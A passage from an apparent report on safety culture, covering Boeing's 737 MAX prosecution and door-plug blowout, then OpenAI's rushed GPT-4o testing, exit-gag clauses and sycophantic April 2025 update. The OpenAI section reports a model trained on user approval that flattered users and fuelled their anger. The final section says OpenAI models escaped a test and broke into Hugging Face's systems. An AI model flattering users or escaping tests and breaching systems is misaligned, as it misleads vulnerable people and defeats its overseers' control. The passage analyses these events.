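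They also use Vaughan's work on NASA to argue that engineers seldom resist their employer's goals, because they have made those goals their own. An engineer who is proud of having avoided simulator training sees no reason to object to that goal. For similar reasons, they reject another scholar's proposal that engineers who fail to act on a danger should risk losing their licences. They think such threats would make employees less willing to talk openly.

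The evidence from Boeing mostly supports Dekker and colleagues. Engineers raised concerns about the single sensor, the repeated activation and the airspeed indicator, and Pierson raised concerns about the factory, but none of them got what they asked for. But at least four authorised representatives knew about the ten-second result, and a telephone call from one of them to the FAA might have changed how it viewed MCAS. The House committee suggested a legal duty to disclose such results. This would be more reliable than teaching employees courage, because an employee who made the call would only be following the rules.

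The disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Herkert and colleagues also criticise the FAA's monitoring of Boeing. Dekker and colleagues credit them with seeing that the failure went beyond individuals, but trace the cause much further, to deregulation and to a company that put its shareholders first. In 2004 Boeing's former president Harry Stonecipher said he had meant to change the company's culture so that it was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". From 2014 a significant part of top executives' long-term pay depended on shareholder returns.

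Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, according to research that the House committee cites. That was more than four times the estimated cost of designing a new plane, so Boeing could have afforded more testing. Dekker and colleagues concede that the research cannot prove that a company less interested in its share price would have spent the money on safety.

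### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. The charge concerned what the employees had told the FAA, so it could not settle whether the design was negligent.

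Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict weakens any account in which one dishonest pilot deceived the regulator. The FAA could still have been badly misinformed, because prosecutors had to prove fraud, and an employee may pass on incomplete information without knowing it is incomplete. Boeing's admission is not strong evidence against him, since the company made it as part of a deal to avoid a trial.

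In May 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve the deal. In May 2025 the two sides signed another, under which Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion and the department would drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that the new deal also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

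Some of the victims' families asked Judge O'Connor not to dismiss the case. He dismissed it on 6 November 2025, but agreed with their lawyers that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. He also found that the government had not acted in bad faith. The Justice Department had argued that a trial might end with no further punishment for Boeing, Fortune reported.

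The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. The judges found that the department had not violated the families' rights over the 2025 agreement, and said they had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. Boeing was never tried on this charge. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 payments were about to begin from a $444.5 million fund that Boeing had agreed to set up for the families. Each victim's estate receives an equal share of about $1.28 million.

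## Boeing's factories after the MAX crashes: do workers report problems?

After the two crashes, Boeing had strong reason to repair its flow of safety information, since regulators, prosecutors and Congress were all watching it. In 2019 it launched Speak Up, an online channel for employees to report safety and quality problems confidentially. In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system, a formal company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging the risks and checking that remedies work.

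On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole beside row 26. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. All 177 people aboard survived, eight of them with minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. Four bolts should have held it in place, but they were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

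### Five rivets and four bolts

The fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton with the plug bolted shut. On 1 September 2023, Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame next to it. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the rivets, so its contractors at Renton had to replace them. They could not reach the rivets until Boeing opened the plug.

The job took nearly three weeks. On 1 September, workers installed insulation before finishing the check that was supposed to come first. On 6 September, a Spirit mechanic recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing found that they were "just painted over". The mechanic later said he had confused the plane with another one. Spirit then called the damage acceptable, and Boeing disagreed. Meanwhile, the plane moved along the production line from the stage for days one to three of assembly to the stage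 for day ten. Boeing calls a job left unfinished when the plane moves on "traveled work".

Staff rarely needed to open a plug, and the door team member who usually did it, who had about 25 years' experience, was on leave on 18 and 19 September. Someone opened the plug on the morning of the 18th. On the evening of the 19th, when nobody from the door team was on duty, someone closed it without putting the bolts back. A photograph that employees exchanged at about 6:39 that evening, while discussing the cabin interior, shows the plug shut and three of the four bolt positions empty. The fourth is out of view. By the next day, wall panels covered the plug.

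Over the next three months, the plug moved up by fractions of an inch from flight to flight until it came free, which a single bolt in the right place would have prevented.

### Why no inspector looked

Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever anyone undid work that had passed inspection. The record would have cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps for putting everything back and required a new inspection. Nobody wrote one for this plug. On 20 September an inspector signed off the paperwork for the rivet job by checking that colleagues had stamped every listed step. She did not look at the plane, and none of the steps mentioned the bolts.

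Yet Boeing's staff had written about the plug in a separate system that they used to ask each other for help. On 17 September, someone wrote that access to the rivets would "include opening/removing the mid exit door". Another entry that evening read, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." At seven the next morning, someone reported that a mechanic was opening the door. By then the request had reached the director's level. But this system was not part of the plane's production records, so nothing in it could trigger an inspection. Anyone who had compared the two would have seen an open plug with no removal record. This was a simple case of structural secrecy, because the inspectors worked from a different database than the one that held the warning.

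The NTSB never found out who opened or closed the plug. Everyone who gave a statement denied knowing. Boeing kept factory security video for only 30 days, and the accident came more than three months after the plug was closed. In June 2024 a Boeing executive told journalists, "we know the move crew closed the plug", referring to the workers who prepare planes to leave the factory. At a hearing that August she agreed that the interviews had not identified who did it.

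### An instruction that grew to fifty pages

By the time of the missing record, Boeing had known for ten years that its staff had trouble with this rule. It revised the instruction on removals 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases, nine of which Boeing itself disclosed to the FAA. One of those involved a wing panel that came off in flight. Employees filed 35 Speak Up reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024.

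Workers did report problems with removals, but Boeing failed to work out what the reports meant. A Boeing vice-president told investigators that whenever the company found people not following its instruction on removals, it tried to clarify the instruction or add to it. By 2023 the instruction was more than 50 pages long, and more of it covered when a removal record was unnecessary than when one was required. These changes were meant to prevent mistakes but probably made them more likely. Boeing began a formal risk review of removals in June 2023 but had not finished it when the plane left the factory.

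The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors recorded 68 possible violations at Renton. None referred to the removal instruction, although the FAA had raised seven cases about it since 2018. The FAA also normally destroyed records of closed cases after five years, which makes a ten-year pattern hard to see. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

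Some evidence favours Boeing. Its records show 62 earlier occasions when staff opened or removed a plug, all with the right paperwork, though this count would miss any openings that nobody recorded. The stronger evidence is that after the accident, airlines checked 169 other planes of the same model and found every bolt in place. This suggests that missing bolts were very rare, even if missing removal records were more common.

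### Was the factory in a hurry?

The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not name schedule pressure as a cause. But Boeing's production decisions had changed its workforce. Monthly 737 output was about 52 before the crashes, fell below ten during the pandemic, and had recovered to between 30 and 38 before the accident. Boeing lost many of its most experienced workers in the slump, then hired quickly from 2022, often taking people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of workers with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30% over a decade.

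This was a loss of safety knowledge, because much of what the door team knew was not in any manual or training plan. Of the five members the NTSB interviewed, four had worked on 737 doors for less than two years and had never opened a plug. The experienced man had shown one or possibly two colleagues how to do it. Boeing routinely assessed whether it was ready to build planes faster, including whether it had enough parts and staff, but it did not assess how hiring so many beginners might affect safety.

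Several of the workers interviewed mentioned pressure, but most thought it a normal part of the job, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers. A few feared reprisals, including a manager and a door team leader. The team leader did not trust the reporting systems to be anonymous and felt at risk while Boeing was trying to find out who had opened the plug. These interviews are weak evidence either way, because the group was small and its members were talking to investigators about an accident in their own workplace. The NTSB prepared a wider survey of Boeing's staff but could not carry it out because of a long strike, so it could not determine whether harmful pressure existed on the production line.

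### Surveys that asked different questions

Others had already surveyed parts of Boeing's workforce. Most of these surveys, like the one in 2016, covered Boeing's authorised representatives. Levin reported on a 2021 FAA survey in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. One employee in that survey said that pressure from design engineers "happens all the time". The following year, Boeing commissioned a survey from Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor. Gates described the results in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*. Later figures appear in Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025).

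Factory workers have received less attention. The main figure comes from an internal Boeing survey from May 2024. Gulf News reported that Democratic staff of a Senate subcommittee released the survey before a hearing.

| Date | Who ran it | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2021 | FAA | Authorised representatives; number unclear | 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence |
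| Spring 2022 | Soltes, for Boeing | 71% of just over 1,000 representatives | 14% perceived interference; 24% were concerned about retaliation |
| May 2024 | Boeing | About 2,100 workers | Less than half of frontline manufacturing staff said schedule pressure had not lowered their team's standards |
| 2024 | An outside company, for Boeing | 67% of more than 900 representatives | 8.9% had perceived interference in the past 12 months |

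The 35% and 14% in the first two rows aren't comparable enough to show a decline. The FAA's question covered any conflict of interest or lack of independence, which is broader than interference by a manager. It was also unclear how many people the FAA had asked or whether they were typical. Employees may also answer a regulator differently than they would answer a professor working for their employer.

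Boeing preferred to compare 2022 with its own survey of 2019, in which 44% reported undue pressure and 37% were concerned about retaliation. Concern about retaliation had fallen to 24% by 2022. That comparison is more useful than the one between "undue pressure" and "interference", which may not mean the same thing to respondents. Staff turnover could also explain some of the improvement. Many experienced engineers left during the pandemic, and the FAA complained that some of their replacements lacked the necessary expertise. New representatives have had less time to encounter interference, so the figures could have improved somewhat even if managers behaved no differently.

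The best evidence of progress is Boeing's yearly survey, in which the share of representatives reporting interference fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. The first and last surveys each drew 600 to 700 answers, so a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The main doubt is that a third of representatives did not reply, and people who distrust the company may also be the most likely to ignore its survey. Boeing's summary of the 2024 results also gives no new figure for fear of retaliation, which had been more worrying than interference.

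Soltes thought 24% was not especially high, because about 20% of employees at any large multinational typically report such fear. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, called it "a terrible result". Dostert has the better case, because these engineers act on the regulator's behalf and their job includes telling managers that a design is unsafe. The level of fear at an ordinary company is too high for people in that role.

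The factory survey result is easy to misread because it contains a double negative. Some workers may have given a neutral answer, so the result does not show that more than half thought their team had lowered its standards. The number of frontline workers among the 2,100 is also unclear. Even so, the survey came four months after the blowout, when Boeing was promoting its safety reforms and managers had strong reason to put quality first. The result does not contradict the better figures from the representatives, who do different work. Boeing's safety management system had reached the engineers first, and the NTSB found that it was not yet fully in place on the 737 line.

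### What the expert panel heard about Speak Up

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing managed safety. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and had almost finished when the door plug failed. Its task did not include investigating accidents. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

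The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. Executives had produced policies, training courses and slogans, but many employees could not explain what these were for. Boeing's slogan for good communication was "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking or listening. Many employees also doubted that the safety programme would last.

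Employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and were unsure which of several reporting systems to use. Those who did file a report did not always learn the outcome. The manager assigned to investigate might also be in charge of the reporting employee's pay, promotion and discipline. That gives employees a good reason to keep quiet even if the manager is fair, because they can't know that in advance.

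Most employees preferred to tell their manager about problems directly, as the NTSB also heard at Renton. This can work well for a single problem, since a good manager may fix it the same day. But the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded such conversations or followed them up systematically. If ten mechanics each tell a different manager about the same confusing instruction, the company may never learn that there were ten complaints.

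The panel noticed two weaker signs of Boeing's priorities. In August 2023 the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The change of wording is weak evidence, but the bonus figures are more informative. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022, though the panel noted that this might have changed for 2023.

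The panel also held that "the onus was on Boeing" to demonstrate its commitment to safety, whereas at Thiokol engineers had to prove the danger. The panel asked for objective evidence of a commitment that matched Boeing's own descriptions and did not find it. Boeing therefore failed the test, but a lack of evidence does not prove that its managers did not care. The panel relied mainly on interviews and usually wrote "many" or "some" instead of giving numbers. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

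The panel did find improvements. Boeing had moved its authorised representatives into a separate reporting structure, which left managers fewer opportunities to interfere. Managers could still retaliate, though, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

### Boeing's reforms and its own figures

Boeing has since changed Speak Up in ways that address several of these complaints. The company no longer assigns a report to the filer's direct manager, and employees can track their reports online. Boeing says the number of reports rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024.

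The increase in reports may mean that staff were "more comfortable raising issues", as one of Boeing's engineering leaders concluded. But Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees to report hazards that year, and the blowout would have made people look harder for faults. Some of the new reports may be complaints that employees would once have made to their manager in person. Having them in writing would still be useful, because the company can count and compare written reports. Judging whether the new system works would require knowing how many reports led to a repair or a change of procedure, and how quickly.

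The factory reforms are more concrete. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* (2026), a company web page last updated in July 2026, lists these among others:

- Boeing has halved the length of the removal instruction and retrained production staff on it.
- Before a plane moves to the next position, staff check that the important work is finished. If it isn't, they must assess the risk and plan how to control it.
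- Unfinished jobs on 737s leaving the factory have fallen by 50% since March 2024.
- Defects in 737 fuselage assembly are down by an average of 40% compared with 2025.

These are Boeing's own figures, but unfinished jobs and fuselage defects are closer to the cause of the blowout than any survey of attitudes. Boeing also randomly audits documented removals. These audits can show whether staff complete the paperwork correctly, but they would not have caught the door plug, because nobody had documented its removal. A change to the plug itself should be more reliable. Boeing and Spirit have designed a device that prevents workers from fitting the wall panel over an unsecured plug, and cords that keep removed bolts hanging in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start installing them on new planes in 2026, once they were certified.

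Boeing also tracks six indicators of how well the factory is running, including the share of employees who are proficient in core skills, the hours spent redoing work and the number of unfinished jobs. These are better measures than the injury rates BP relied on at Texas City, because they concern the condition of the product. None of them tracks whether employees report the problems they see.

The FAA has continued to find serious faults. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million penalty for hundreds of quality violations at Renton and at Spirit's factory in Kansas, and Boeing paid in January 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressured an authorised representative to approve a plane that did not meet the standards. The penalty was the legal maximum, but it was only about a quarter of what Moody's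 once estimated Boeing earned on a single MAX.

### More planes and fewer employees

The FAA limited 737 MAX production after the blowout and lifted the cap in October 2025. By November 2026 Boeing was increasing output and working with the agency to raise it further. On 9 November Boeing's airliner business announced that 5% of its jobs would go, because production was set to rise more gradually, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026).

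The next day Don Ruhmann, Boeing's safety chief, told a conference in Montreal that managers who relied only on dashboards and reports could become "disconnected", because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. He said employees would keep coming forward if they felt heard, respected and, above all, protected. The history of the removal instruction supports only part of this, since employees had sent in reports about it for years and managers on the factory floor knew that someone was opening the plug.

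The job cuts may make employees feel less protected. Boeing lost many experienced workers in the pandemic, and when output recovered it did not have enough people who knew the rare jobs. The company now keeps better records of who is trained for what, which should make such gaps easier to see. The risk depends on who leaves and on whether employees believe a safety report could count against them. The expert panel found that managers could still use furlough rankings to retaliate against authorised representatives, and that threat is more serious when the company is cutting jobs.

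## OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024–2025: launch dates, user metrics and testers' doubts

A company that runs a chatbot can replace the software for all its users within a day or two, while repairing a faulty airliner takes mechanics and spare parts. Quick replacement makes mistakes easier to undo, but it can also make careful testing before a release seem less urgent. In May 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched GPT-4o, a new model, or trained system that produces the chatbot's answers. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model unusually flattering. Staff had doubts about the testing before the launch and about the product itself before the update.

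### Who tests a model before release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week after the April update, describes the company's usual checks on a new model. Automated tests measure how well the model handles mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety tests mainly check whether a malicious user could get harmful help from it. For the most capable models, this includes help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In red teaming, employees and outside experts try to make the model misbehave. Experienced staff also spend time talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and staff compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. Third-party evaluators such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, sometimes test a model before release, but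 OpenAI decides whether to launch.

### A launch party before the tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In a July article reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post cited three people who said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. The tests checked for catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use them. The testers fitted them into a single week. OpenAI had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one of the three said the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

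A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough but that the timing had been "squeezed". He added that the team had rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

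The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless, because OpenAI would have had a tested product to launch either way. It also shows how firmly the date was fixed, since OpenAI would have responded to bad results by launching a different version on the same day. Staff had expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report any danger that the rushed tests had missed. But many of them were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the long-term risks of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

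Two lawsuits link the launch date to competition with Google. One was filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the launch forward to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also allege that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming (Tech Policy Press). The other was filed by Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI had planned the release for later in 2024 and moved it to the day before Google was due to present its rival model, Gemini. The complaint cites no document or witness for this change of plan.

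Even if these allegations are true, they don't directly connect the rushed week of testing to what happened to Raine and Lines. Those tests were for catastrophic risks, so a few more weeks of them would probably have revealed little about how GPT-4o affected a distressed person over months. Extra red teaming might have revealed more, depending on what the red team looked for.

### Shares in exchange for silence

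*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published four days after the launch, explained why so few former employees were talking about the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or acknowledge that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing and said he had given up a large sum by doing so. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

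Altman apologised the next day and said he had not known about the clause. Piper then published internal documents in Vox. In April 2023, Altman had signed the papers that gave OpenAI this power over former employees' shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter that spelled out the condition. Kwon told staff that the clause had existed since 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month before.

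Some people at OpenAI understood the clause well enough to use it, though a signature doesn't prove that an executive read every page. In two cases they gave departing employees seven days to sign, and they warned one who asked for more time that refusing "could impact your equity". When another consulted a lawyer, the company instead told him that he would be excluded from future share sales. OpenAI is a private company whose employees can sell shares only when it arranges a sale, so he would have kept his shares but been unable to sell them.

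Within a week of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. OpenAI also said it would not cancel vested equity and would drop the clause from its exit papers. Piper noted that OpenAI had not yet ruled out excluding critics from share sales, though a spokesperson said former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price as everyone else.

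The clause was older than ChatGPT, so it did not originate in the race with Google. Neither of Piper's articles identifies a safety problem that the clause kept hidden. The damage was probably more general, because OpenAI had given former employees a large financial reason not to criticize it. Former employees know how a company handles safety and no longer depend on it for a salary, so they can speak more freely and with more knowledge than almost anyone else. OpenAI's agreements covered any criticism, while GM's confidential settlements restricted what one family could tell another about a crash. The Washington Post later reported that employees had complained to the US financial regulator about such restrictions, which brought whistleblower law into the dispute.

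### From months to days

After the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had shortened testing instead. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says that testers had only days with the new o3 model, whereas OpenAI had tested GPT-4, its main model of 2023, for six months. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people, some OpenAI staff and some outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

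One person who tested o3 blamed competition and said, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." The same tester called this "reckless", according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. (Lines's lawyers quote the remark as if it were about GPT-4o, which came out a year earlier.)

Similarly, METR received an early version of another model, GPT-4.5, a week before its release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR later wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and that the model could probably do better on its tests if evaluators tried harder to draw out its abilities.

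Former employees also had two specific complaints. The first was that OpenAI sometimes tested a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in training, and then released a later version. The second concerned OpenAI's promise to test versions that its staff had trained further on dangerous subjects, to see how much harm a determined expert could do with them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping this promise.

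OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that no agreed standard required the extra training. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results, had found that neither o3 nor a smaller model exceeded the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement.

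Automating tests is reasonable for hazards that someone has already thought of. A computer can put the same questions to each new model far faster than people can, and GPT-4's six months of testing does not prove that its successors needed as long. But automation doesn't help much with hazards nobody has written a test for. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

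Employees also had trouble knowing whether OpenAI was keeping its promises. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised." This is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, and it would have made it hard for most staff to object that a test was missing.

### The update that users liked

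The April 2025 update tested OpenAI's reliance on automated checks within weeks of the newspaper report. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of those that score well. The score combines signals such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal helped weaken the one that had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI had also made several other changes to the model, and each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

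The fullest account of what followed is the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the update and gave the best few to some users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

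| Evidence before the release | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Supported the launch |
| A/B test | Users liked HH and returned more often | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers' conversations | Something felt "slightly off" | Did not stop the launch |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI ran none | None |

OpenAI's review presents the decision as a choice between good measurements and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Boisjoly had faced the same difficulty on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, when people asked him to quantify a danger he had seen but could not measure. At OpenAI, too, the side with numbers had the advantage, and those who wanted to wait had to prove their case.

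OpenAI and the New York Times give different accounts of how clear the testers' warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed sycophancy among themselves but reported something vaguer to the people in charge. OpenAI also had a reason to describe the warning as vague, because a clear warning would have made the launch harder to defend.

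### What nobody measured

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its published rules for ChatGPT already discouraged the behavior, and its rival Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying sycophancy and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of its release process.

OpenAI's own research had also given it a reason to distrust the usage figures. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harmed them, but it does mean that a rise in daily use can be a bad sign. By April 2025 the product team treated the share of users who returned each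 day or week as an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson defended this measure by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but users who return for flattery or out of dependence raise the figure just as much. BP's injury rate had a similar flaw, because it could improve while the refinery was becoming more dangerous.

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling e-mails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress, so OpenAI didn't know how many conversations were disturbing.

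Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions, although people talk to ChatGPT at length. The lawyers infer this from a document about a later model, GPT-5, which is not direct evidence of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. OpenAI did acknowledge in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

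The lawyers also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on self-harm five days before the 2024 launch. Until then, they say, ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the old guideline they reproduce is narrower, covering content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The new rule required the model to listen, encourage the user to seek support and provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". This relied on the model behaving well for as long as the user kept talking, though many counsellors might approve of most of the rule.

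### Four days, and a return to an older version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's review describes more serious effects, such as validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was fast compared with the earlier cases, such as GM's, where more than nine years passed between the first inquiry and a recall. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of them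 to the problem.

The replacement, a version from late March known as GG, was also sycophantic, but less so. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to return to an earlier version because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH, the April update, was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these crises. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH was released. If ChatGPT contributed to the crises, the versions that OpenAI kept in service are a more likely cause than the one it withdrew. The newspaper's count does not show how many of these people would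 have become ill anyway.

### What OpenAI changed

In its review, OpenAI promised to treat a model's behaviour, including its honesty and personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates first on volunteers who would give direct feedback, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The first promise matters most because it changes what a doubtful tester has to prove. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI keeps it only if the company disclosed which launches it delayed or blocked for this reason.

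GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also began searching conversations for signs of suicide risk, and parents can now receive alerts. In a sample of conversations, Heidecke's team found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be equivalent to about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill, but OpenAI had no such figure before.

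Not every change made the process stricter. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework for assessing severe risks and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Commercial pressure also returned quickly. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

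OpenAI has since put more emphasis on outside testing, which its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes as a protection against blind spots. Its precautions have also begun to affect models still in development. In September 2026 the company said it had paused some training of its latest models after an incident involving its AI agents (Fortune, 2026).

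## Testing frontier AI models in 2026: time, access and disclosure

The worst of GPT-4o's flattery came to light only after OpenAI released the update. In 2026, AI models began to do damage before release, while companies were still testing them or using them internally. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The most capable models now existed only inside the companies, so outsiders knew largely what the companies chose to show them.

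### Days instead of weeks

About a week after the Hugging Face breach, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from third-party evaluators. Some said they now had days to study a new model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. They often had to share a single rate-limited connection with other testers, and they hit the limit before they could test the model thoroughly. Axios did not name these testers or the companies that had cut their time, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is. Their accounts are consistent with METR's experience in 2025, when it had a single week to test GPT-4.5.

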